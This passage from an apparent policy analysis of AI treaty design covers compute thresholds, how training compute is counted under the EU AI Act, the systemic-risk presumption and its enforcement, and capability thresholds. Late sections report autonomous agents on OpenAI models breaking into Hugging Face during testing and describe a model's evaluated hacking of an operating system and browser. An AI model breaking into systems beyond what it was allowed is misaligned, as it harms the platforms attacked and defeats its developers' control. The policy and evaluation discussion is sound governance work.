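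Part of that margin allows for later gains in training efficiency. MIRI expected a treaty to take effect one or two years after the proposal, and cited an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP after two years would produce a model roughly as capable as one trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start, which is more than DeepSeek-R1 used.

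The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods. Monitors of runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would probably check that developers used only methods that existed before the treaty. Nobody would check smaller runs, so MIRI is betting that even illegally developed methods could not produce a superintelligence with less than 10^22 FLOP.

The need to monitor compliance is a reason to set a higher threshold. MIRI notes that a run of 10^26 on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than a run of 10^24 on 1,000, but it chose not to give much weight to this difference. Koopmanschap and Barten's work suggests that this choice could make compliance much harder to monitor. They find that satellites can reliably detect sites with about 10,000 H100 chips or the equivalent, which draw some 10 megawatts and need distinctive cooling equipment. At 1,000 chips the cooling looks like that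 of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

At half their rated speed, 100 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about eight months, and 10,000 would reach 10^26 in the same time. Satellites could therefore help enforce a ban at 10^26, but the chips needed to break a ban at 10^24 could fit inside a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000-chip figure for satellite detection comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But a government that tried to hide a site could conceal a larger one.

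A low threshold depends much more on tracking chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because so few companies can make them. If tracking worked, inspectors would need to search only for chips already in circulation, but on the order of a million of those may have no known owner. MIRI's plan would monitor every cluster of more than 16 H100s, though its staff admit they probably couldn't reliably detect clusters of that size. They add that 16 chips would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. That assumes full speed, so a real run would take longer.

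*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that better distributed training methods might let a developer build a dangerous model across several clusters, each small enough to be legal. The treaty's parties could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or by lowering the size limit, but a lower size limit would make tracking more intrusive.

Finally, MIRI wants to leave hobbyists and ordinary computer users alone. One H100 would need almost four months at full speed to reach 10^22 FLOP, so few people would do it by accident. The same chip would reach Miotti's lower threshold of 10^21 in about twelve days, so a student project could plausibly cross it. This comparison ignores that his draft counts operations at a different numerical precision.

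### Banning a run or examining it

Heim and Koessler defend a much more limited use of compute thresholds. They would use them as a first filter, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also suggests, and so exempt the great majority of models from further duties. The developer of a model above the threshold would notify the regulator, evaluate the model and assess its risks. Which lasting safety measures the developer had to take would depend on the results, not the FLOP figure.

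Some precautions are needed before a model has been tested. For example, a developer may need strong security during training because a thief could steal the weights at that stage. Heim and Koessler accept compute as a trigger for such measures if the developer can drop them once tests show that they are unnecessary. They compare this to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks. The number of users is a reason to examine a platform, even though it does not show that the platform is harmful.

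Heim and Koessler argue that cruder measures should generally trigger less burdensome and less final duties. Stricter duties should also have higher thresholds, other things being equal. MIRI's treaty does the reverse, banning training runs at a tenth of the compute at which the EU begins to require evaluations.

This disagreement is about the consequences of mistakes. A filter that selects a harmless model wastes the developer's time and money on testing, while a ban that covers one deprives everyone of whatever the model could have done. MIRI accepts that loss because it believes that allowing a dangerous model could lead to human extinction. Someone who thinks the chance of this is very small, or expects tests during training to give enough warning, has little reason to accept a ban at 10^24.

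A licensing requirement is stricter than a filter but less strict than a ban. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* envisages that only developers who submit to oversight could train potentially risky frontier systems, with audits or risk assessments before a run starts. MIRI's monitored band is similar. Licensing can stop a harmless run, but only after an official has examined it.

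### Hooker's objection

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that compute thresholds as then implemented were shortsighted and likely to fail. She says the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly, and that nobody has a good record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. She adds that no policy had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. Hooker then led the research arm of Cohere, an AI company with an interest in how such thresholds are set, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* draws on her essay to advise policymakers. Her evidence can be judged separately from that interest.

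Much of that evidence concerns small models that beat large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B also easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On a public leaderboard, a growing number of models with more than 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size.

These comparisons are weaker evidence against a compute threshold than they look, because they measure parameters, not compute. By the rule of thumb above, a small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a large one trained on little. But Hooker also shows that cleaner data and better training methods can raise performance without more compute, which is an objection to a FLOP threshold.

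The shift towards reinforcement learning and inference compute, which Ball and Ramakrishnan also cite against compute triggers, has strengthened her case. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the compute used in the first large training run as an example of a proxy that can go wrong. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. In 2024, Heim and Koessler thought improvements after the first run were unlikely to let a model catch up with others trained on orders of magnitude more compute. The hundredfold reduction is only a possibility, but if it is even roughly right, the model trained on 10^24 FLOP could match some models above the American threshold.

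Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks what a threshold is for. A first filter can be imprecise if a later test exempts the harmless models the filter caught. *Beyond Training* also accepts compute thresholds as a useful first filter, but not as a way to govern what happens after training.

This is a good reply for models above the threshold, because the second test corrects the mistake. It does not help with dangerous models below the threshold, such as the small but capable ones in Hooker's argument, because nobody is required to test them. Drafters could lower the threshold for light duties such as notification, which would produce many more reports, or add a trigger that does not depend on compute. Heim and Koessler themselves suggest combining compute with capability tests or the number of users if scaling laws become less reliable.

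The reply therefore supports using a compute threshold to require notice, evaluations and temporary security measures. It supports a licence only if the authority decides each application on evidence about the planned run and the developer's safeguards. It does not support a ban, because a ban would stop a model before it reached the second test. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise warns against using compute to define when a risky activity may go ahead.

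Supporters of a ban need a different argument. MIRI's staff expect compute to track capability more closely once the treaty restricts research into better methods, since those methods do much to weaken the link. But the ban would then depend on far more intrusive controls, because governments would have to supervise what researchers study as well as what chips compute. If the research limits failed, a ban fixed at 10^24 would gradually allow more dangerous models.

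## Counting the compute in a training run

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is hard to apply until the parties agree on which compute counts toward it. Besides the main training run, a developer uses compute for failed experiments, for generating data with one model to train another, and for unreleased helper models. The same project can be above or below the threshold depending on which of these uses count.

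The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count training compute under the EU's AI Act. They are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. *Measuring Training Compute* (2024) gives shorter recommendations. It comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, who have an interest in a narrow count. Erben, Negele and colleagues propose a third set of rules in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (2025). The Commission's Joint Research Centre commissioned the study, but it does not represent the Commission's position.

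### Counting from the design or from the chips

A developer can estimate training compute from the model's design and data, using the rule of thumb of 6 × parameters × tokens. It can also start from the hardware:

training FLOP = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed of one chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. They lose time waiting for data and for earlier calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues put the usual range of utilisation for language models at 20 to 60 percent.

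For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the rule of thumb gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation, which includes the extra computation long texts require, gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 7 percent more.

For the hardware method, Meta used 16,384 H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Suppose the run lasted 68 days at 40 percent utilisation:

16,384 × (68 × 86,400) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

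Wrongly assuming 20 percent would give 1.9 × 10^25, and assuming 60 percent would give 5.7 × 10^25. Both of these and the correct figure are above the EU's threshold of 10^25. But if the same cluster ran for only 17 days, the three figures would be 4.8 × 10^24, 9.5 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, and the model's legal status would depend on which percentage was assumed.

The developer can measure utilisation once the run is under way, but has to forecast it before then. An inspector or cloud company that knows only the number of chips and hours cannot measure it. In 23 cases where developers had disclosed enough to use both methods, the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

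Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method, because outsiders can check it without learning the model's design. However, it counts everything the chips did, including work that the rules exclude. The design-based method can assign operations to each stage of training, but checking it requires details that developers keep secret.

The study would therefore require both estimates and average them. Its main text uses the geometric mean and its annex the harmonic mean, which is slightly lower. Estimates of 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25 average just over 10^25 by the geometric mean and just under it by the harmonic mean, so a treaty would have to specify which one to use.

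The Commission accepts any method that, in the developer's best judgement, gives an estimate accurate to within 30 percent. The Forum would allow simplifications that together change the total by less than 5 percent. Under the Commission's margin, a developer could honestly report 8 × 10^24 for a run that actually used 1.04 × 10^25. An error of this size matters less if compute serves only as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler want, than if it triggers a ban. To allow for this error, a treaty could require notice whenever the top of the margin exceeds the threshold.

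All three sets of rules count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Erben and colleagues say that precision makes only a marginal difference to ability when two models use the same total FLOP, which is a good reason to count operations this way. Chips can typically perform twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, so an estimate based on hardware has to use the peak speed for the format used in training.

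They make an exception for experimental models whose parameters take up about one bit each, suggesting that the 6 in the rule of thumb could fall to 0.16. But they derive that figure from energy use, not from a count of operations. A treaty that adopted it would reduce the compute counted for such a run almost fortyfold. The Forum's rule also covers integer arithmetic, which a treaty that mentioned only "floating-point operations" might leave out.

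### Failed runs, synthetic data and reinforcement learning

Failed experiments don't count under any of the three sets of rules. The Commission excludes them because they improve the model only through the lessons people learn from them. The Commission and the Forum also exclude recomputation, in which chips calculate intermediate results again to save memory. Recomputing all of them would increase the operation count by about a third, from the usual six per parameter and token to about eight, without making the model more capable.

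The exclusion for failed runs needs a limit, because a developer may abandon a model and then use it to generate training data for its successor. The Commission would count the compute used to generate the data, but not the compute used to train the abandoned model. A treaty that bans runs above a threshold should also measure each abandoned run against that threshold, since the developer still has whatever model the run produced.

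The rules differ most over synthetic data, which is training data generated by a model. The Commission counts the compute used to generate it unless the data are publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data that other models could reuse, though they acknowledge that the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The Forum's brief does not mention synthetic data.

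Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with policy writers from Google DeepMind, estimates that generating synthetic data for the phi-4 model took about a quarter as much compute as its main training run. Epoch AI calls this a relatively extreme case. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text. That makes sense for data someone else published, but a developer should not be able to exclude its own synthetic data by publishing it first. A developer that buys private synthetic data may not know how much compute went into it, so the treaty would need either to require the seller to disclose a figure or to set a standard estimate.

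In reinforcement learning, most of the compute can go into generating the model's attempts at a task, so a rule that counted only parameter updates could miss most of it. AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and about 10^11 FLOP to train on it. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the moves depended on the model's state at that moment. The Commission's general rule, which counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, would also include both. The Forum has no specific rule on this.

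The Commission excludes the compute used to train a reward model, a separate model that scores the main model's attempts. Epoch AI objects that the quality of the scoring directly affects what the main model learns, and that building a reward model can involve generating millions of responses. It also found that the compute used to train models to reason had grown roughly tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for the first large training run. A rule that excludes part of this compute would therefore miss a larger share of the total each year.

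Testing is a better candidate for exclusion. The Commission does not count compute used for evaluations or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), so more testing does not move a developer closer to the threshold. Erben and colleagues warn against also exempting safety training, because it is often hard to separate from training that makes a model more capable.

### Building on other models

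Distillation uses compute in three steps: training the teacher, running the teacher to produce its outputs, and training the student on them. The Commission explicitly excludes the teacher's training. Erben and colleagues would also exclude it if the teacher is already finished, but would count the compute used to run the teacher for the student. The Forum does not mention distillation, though it counts models separately if their developer never trained them together.

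Epoch AI points out that counting only the student's own training compute ignores the teacher's, which largely determines what the student can learn. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. But if all the teacher's compute counted towards every student, even a tiny student of a frontier model would exceed the threshold, however little it could do. A more sensible rule would leave the teacher's compute out of the total and require the developer to name the teacher, so that the authority can decide whether to test the student.

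Merging combines the parameters of several models into one. The Commission adds up the training compute of all the merged models. The Forum also adds up the models' training compute if the developer trains the combined model further, but not if the models only run alongside each other, like a chatbot and a separate safety filter.

Erben and colleagues would generally count a shared starting model once and add the compute unique to each version. But if a developer combined existing models as specialised parts of a larger one, they would count only the largest part. For ten models of 10^25 FLOP each, they would count 10^25 FLOP, while the Commission would count 10^26. They argue that combining models does not necessarily create new abilities, but concede that a developer could use the rule to hide compute. Adding up the parts is safer for a treaty if the developer can later show that the combined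 model is no more capable than one of its parts.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model normally becomes the provider of the new model, with its own legal duties, if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP for models in the Act's highest risk class and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. The Commission chose a fraction because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model. It expects few modifications to reach the limit at present.

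Under this rule, the duty to notify the Commission can depend on who does the additional training. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The Commission treats this as part of the same model, so the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer must notify the Commission. If an unrelated company does the reinforcement learning instead, it uses less than a third of the original compute, and neither company would ordinarily have to notify the Commission. The one-third rule is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide otherwise.

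The other gap concerns very large models. A third of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it without becoming its provider. That is more than the AI Act's threshold for an entire model. MIRI's draft treaty avoids this with a fixed limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training. A treaty with lighter duties could set the limit at a fraction of the original model's compute or a fixed amount, whichever is lower, and count successive modifications together.

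The Forum's brief recommends that a developer with several variants of one model report only the best variant in each period, such as every six months. This saves paperwork, but the developer could choose what "best" means, and the variant with the highest general scores may not be the most dangerous. The brief does not cover modification by other companies.

### One project under two rules

Imagine a company that trains a model partly on private data written by a larger model, which it also developed.

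| Part of the project | FLOP | Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 8.0 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning | 0.8 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts |
| Generating the private data | 1.8 × 10^24 | Counts | Left out |
| Abandoned experiments | 3.0 × 10^24 | Left out | Left out |
| Training the larger model | 40 × 10^24 | Left out | Left out |
| Total that counts | | 1.06 × 10^25 | 8.8 × 10^24 |

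The project's compute is above 10^25 under the Commission's rules and below it under those of Erben and colleagues. A developer following the Forum's brief could also report 8.8 × 10^24, since the brief has no rule on synthetic data. If everything counted, the total would be about 5.4 × 10^25, so even the Commission's rules leave out four-fifths of the compute. Most of the omitted compute was used to train the larger model, which would exceed the threshold on its own. Leaving it out reduces the treaty's coverage if the larger model falls outside the treaty, for example because its developer is in a country that has not joined.

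### What the treaty text should settle

The treaty itself should set the rules that determine who has a duty. It should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities unless an annex excludes it, so that new training methods are covered from the start. Erben and colleagues recommend this default, and the Commission's general rule is similar. The treaty should also say who is responsible for a modified model, whether the compute used to train reused parameters counts toward the new model's total, and what happens when an estimate is too uncertain to classify a run. Companies that train a model together should count as one developer; otherwise, they could divide the work so that each stayed below the threshold.

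A technical annex can list the formulas, the peak speeds of chips, the rules for recomputation and low precision, the permitted margin of error and the exclusions. Distillation, synthetic data and merging need a general principle in the treaty and detailed rules in the annex, because the methods keep changing. Erben and colleagues say their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

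The EU's experience also supports using an annex that the parties can amend quickly. The Commission's draft guidelines gave 10^22 FLOP as an example of a threshold for general-purpose models, according to a comparison of the draft and final texts by the law firm Orrick, *EU Commission* (2025). The final text, published about three months after the consultation opened, uses 10^23. The Commission raised the figure because several of the smaller models it was based on were academic or non-profit research projects, which the Commission considered unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. If the draft figure had been in the body of a treaty, correcting it could have required every party to ratify an amendment.

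## The European Union's systemic-risk presumption

Under the EU's AI Act, the amount of compute used to train a model helps determine the developer's duties. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, but the developer may try to prove that it does not. Lawyers call this a rebuttable presumption. Heim and Koessler defended compute thresholds on the assumption that a later test would exempt harmless models, and the Act provides a legal procedure for such an exemption.

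### How a model enters the class

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the abilities of the most capable models and could cause large-scale harm to health, safety, security or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 51* classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

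Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The test is therefore relative capability, and training compute is only evidence of it. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A model trained with less compute can still meet the definition if benchmarks or other technical evaluations show that it does.

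The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. The second case matters because the Act's recitals expect developers, who allocate compute well in advance, to know before training ends, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out.

With the notice, the developer may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the arguments are too weak, the Commission must reject them and the model stays in the systemic-risk class. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the case has to rest on the model's capabilities. Arguing that the developer is careful or has few customers would presumably not be enough.

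Suppose a company uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model mostly on speech and translation in two hundred languages. Tests of the finished model might show that it writes poor code, knows little biology and cannot carry out long tasks by itself. But if the company knew from the start that the run would cross the threshold, its notice would be due before it had those results. It would then have to base its arguments on forecasts, for example from smaller models trained in the same way. A treaty could avoid this problem by letting developers submit their evidence after the notice.

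The definition moves with the frontier, but the figure stays at 10^25 until the Commission amends it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) expected tens of models to pass the figure in the coming months. Many will be well behind the most advanced models, so their developers would have a good argument, based on the wording of Article 3(64), for leaving the class. However, the word "exceptionally" suggests that the Commission should seldom accept this argument. If many developers made it, the Commission would have to either grant many exceptions or keep models in a class whose definition they do not meet.

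### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also place a model in the class by decision, which the Act calls designation. It may do this on its own initiative or after a formal alert from a scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The Commission may also designate a model that poses systemic risks if the developer was required to notify the Commission but did not.

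The criteria for designation in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute used, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The Commission can also consider benchmark results, how autonomously the model works and what tools it can use. Other criteria concern the model's reach, including its number of registered end users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

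Passing the 10,000 figure settles only one criterion, and the Commission still has to decide on the model as a whole. Unlike passing 10^25, passing 10,000 does not put a model in the class or require the developer to notify anyone.

Designation could cover the ten-person company's distilled model, but the Commission would first have to learn that the model exists and gather enough evidence about it. A developer that disagrees can ask for a reassessment six months after the decision, but only if it gives objective, detailed and new reasons. Article 52 gives this right to developers of designated models, but not expressly to those whose rebuttals the Commission has rejected.

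### What crossing each threshold costs

The Act sets a lower tier of duties for all general-purpose models. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language. This figure appears only in the Commission's guidelines, while the 10^25 figure is in the Act itself. At the chip price Heim and Koessler assume, 10^23 FLOP costs about $70,000, a hundredth of the cost of 10^25.

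| Duty | General-purpose model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes, with an open-source exemption | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes, with an open-source exemption | Yes |
| Maintain a copyright policy | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission of the model | No | Yes |
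| Evaluate the model, including by deliberate attempts to make it misbehave | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | Yes |
| Record serious incidents and report them | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its hardware against attack | No | Yes |

The first four duties are mostly paperwork. The last four require security staff, skilled testers and continuing work while the model is on the market. A developer that publishes its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties if it meets certain conditions, but models with systemic risk do not qualify for this exemption under the Commission's guidelines (copy at PPC Land, 2025).

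Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. A company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined €15 million, or 15 percent of its turnover. The Commission can impose these fines on developers that breach the substantive duties, give misleading answers to a formal request or refuse access to a model.

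### Who has to prove what

A fixed rule would impose the extra duties on every model above 10^25 FLOP, and the only possible dispute would be about the FLOP count. This is simple, but the translation company in the example would have to run a full risk programme for a model that may not need one. Under a pure capability rule, the regulator would have to prove that each model was dangerous before the duties applied. The developer could then benefit from saying as little as possible, since it holds nearly all the evidence, including the weights, training records and internal test results.

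A rebuttable presumption gives the developer a reason to share that evidence, because the duties apply unless the developer shows the Commission enough about the model to justify an exception. If the evidence is inconclusive, the model stays in the systemic-risk class.

The duties also appear to apply while the developer and the Commission disagree. Article 51 classifies the model as soon as it meets the condition, and Article 52 neither suspends the duties during the Commission's review nor sets a deadline for its answer. A developer therefore gains little by prolonging the dispute. If the Commission has to designate the model, however, the extra duties begin only after it decides, so the developer benefits from delay.

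The presumption works only if the Commission knows that a training run has crossed the threshold, and it learns this mainly from the developer. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil-society groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. The groups ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. Until it does, a developer that understates its compute can avoid having to rebut the presumption.

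Before the Commission had enforcement powers, it could not compel developers to share evidence about their models. In March 2026, an official of the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, said larger developers had hesitated to share information, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*. By May, the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, without getting access to it, as reported in The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had volunteered access to a comparable model.

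### Notifications, rebuttals and designations so far

The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025. During the first year the European Commission could not fine anyone, and its AI Office held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. Developers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

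Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Searches of public sources in late 2026 found no such list, no official count of notifications, and no confirmed case of a developer contesting the presumption or the Commission designating a model. Such cases may still exist, because developers send their notices and arguments to the Commission privately.

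The Commission seems to have a working list of its own. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in the EU, reports that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions in the Commission's first formal requests for information. His article, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, does not give the number of these developers, and it remains unclear whether the process for leaving the systemic-risk category works.

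### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). In September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it could also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). Under an implementing regulation, available on EUR-Lex, any decision demanding access to a model must specify the technical means, conditions and time limit.

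The AI Office had sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The 24th is more likely, since the 29th was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm represents companies that must answer such requests. One set of questions covered security, independent testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or taken part in the compliance dialogues.

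*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, reported 39 published summaries and gave a preliminary estimate that another 20 were missing. This suggests that many developers had not met even the lighter duties. Anyone can see whether a company has published a summary, whereas outsiders cannot check compliance with most of the systemic-risk duties.

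During testing in July, more than 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic reported similar events. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

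Some outlets, including Punto Informatico in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, call this an investigation. Virkkunen was more cautious, telling ECO that requests for information always come first and that opening investigations is also possible. Public sources from late 2026 show no fine or recall under these powers.

These incidents have led to a legal dispute over when the Act starts to apply. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that the current rules do not cover research, testing or development. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports them because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIII* reproduces this definition. Regnier replies that the Commission can enforce the law from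 the testing phase if a developer loses control of a model and this affects the EU market. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports both positions.

Article 52 gives the Commission's view some support, since a duty to notify before training ends would make little sense if the Act covered only models already on sale. But this doesn't show that all the other duties apply that early. A treaty could avoid the dispute by stating whether each duty begins with training, internal use or release.

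The AI Office has few people for this work. The New Indian Express put its staff at around 125 in October 2026. Virkkunen said in a parliamentary reply that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The totals probably differ because staff were counted at different times or in different ways, but any of these figures would leave only a few dozen people to examine rebuttals, look for models to designate and follow up incidents. Benifei says the office needs more technical staff to match the risks.

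A presumption also suits a small office, because developers above the threshold have duties without a separate decision on each model. Below the threshold, the office must build a case to designate a model, so a shortage of staff is likely to leave dangerous models unregulated.

### What a treaty could borrow

The Commission decides rebuttals for all 27 member states, so a developer cannot seek a more lenient authority elsewhere in the EU. A developer that thinks a decision is unlawful can ask the EU's courts to annul it. A treaty may have no central body with such powers, and an international court, if one has jurisdiction, would normally hear disputes between states, not complaints from companies.

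If each state party ruled on its own developers' rebuttals, a government could exempt its leading company on weak evidence. Other states would see only that the developer of a model above the threshold had been exempted. The treaty could require the government to send them its reasons and the test results, and let any state party refer the case to a panel of technical experts. The duties should stay in force until the panel agrees to lift them. If the panel deadlocked, the duties would still apply, so the developer's government would have a reason to supply better evidence.

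Designation is harder to copy because someone must decide against a particular developer. If the state parties had to agree unanimously, the developer's home state could block the decision. A panel could still issue alerts, as the EU's scientific panel does, and the treaty could oblige the home state to respond by testing the model and reporting the results within a fixed time. That would be weaker than the Commission's power to designate a model.

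Access to evidence may also depend on a government trying to protect its own technology. The New Indian Express reports that the EU waited months to test Mythos after US export control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. The EU can respond to non-cooperation by keeping a model off its large market. A treaty secretariat has no market, so the state parties would have to agree in advance to restrict a model if its home state withheld the evidence.

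## Setting a capability threshold

Under the EU's AI Act, training compute is only evidence of what a model can do. A treaty could instead tie duties directly to a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computers without human help. The September Call, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, refers to "capability thresholds" but leaves treaty drafters to choose the ability and how to test for it.

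### Why ability is a good trigger and a late one

A capability threshold based on hacking would exempt a large translation model that cannot hack and cover a small distilled model that can. It would also need updating less often than a FLOP threshold, because the description of the ability can stay the same when training becomes more efficient.

The drawback of a capability threshold is that a model must exist before anyone can test it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the testing of Astra, the company's next flagship model. On 6 August, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest level of hacking ability on the company's scale. By then the weights could be stolen and the company was already using the model internally, so a treaty ban on training such a model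 would have come too late.

Test results also go out of date. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the first large training run can be equivalent to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model that can't complete a hacking task in March could therefore complete it in June, so one test before release is not enough.

A treaty that requires hacking tests also has to require secure places to run them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face break-in happened during such a test.

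### The parts of a usable clause

A phrase such as "models capable of serious cyberattacks" is too vague for a developer to apply. A usable clause has to settle seven points:

- **The dangerous task.** This is the harm that the parties want to prevent, described closely enough that people can recognise it.
- **The test.** Nobody can let a model attack a real power grid to see whether it succeeds, so some safer exercise has to stand for the task.
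- **The pass mark.** The clause needs a score, and a rule for results too close to call.
- **Tools and effort.** A model with two days, internet access and dozens of copies of itself will achieve more than one with an hour and no tools.
- **The testers.** They could work for the developer, its government, another government or an international body.
- **The timing.** The test could take place during training, before internal use, before release or at regular intervals.
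- **The consequence.** A high score could require a report, stronger security, limits on access or a halt.

A treaty's main text could fix the task, who tests models on it, and what follows if a model can do it. The test itself belongs in an annex, which is easier to amend, because developers will eventually train on any test that stays the same for long.

### Levels that companies set for themselves

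OpenAI and Anthropic have both written capability thresholds that drafters can use as models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a High and a Critical level. In cybersecurity, a High model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model can either find unknown flaws and build working attacks "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. "Hardened" means strongly protected.

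OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026 and named Astra its first Critical model on 1 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the evidence. Experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, along with standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised for safety but offered no ideas. Astra took control of the operating system within 12 hours. It broke through the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the normal protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

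Irregular, a security company that also tested Astra, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of its attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers and phones. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

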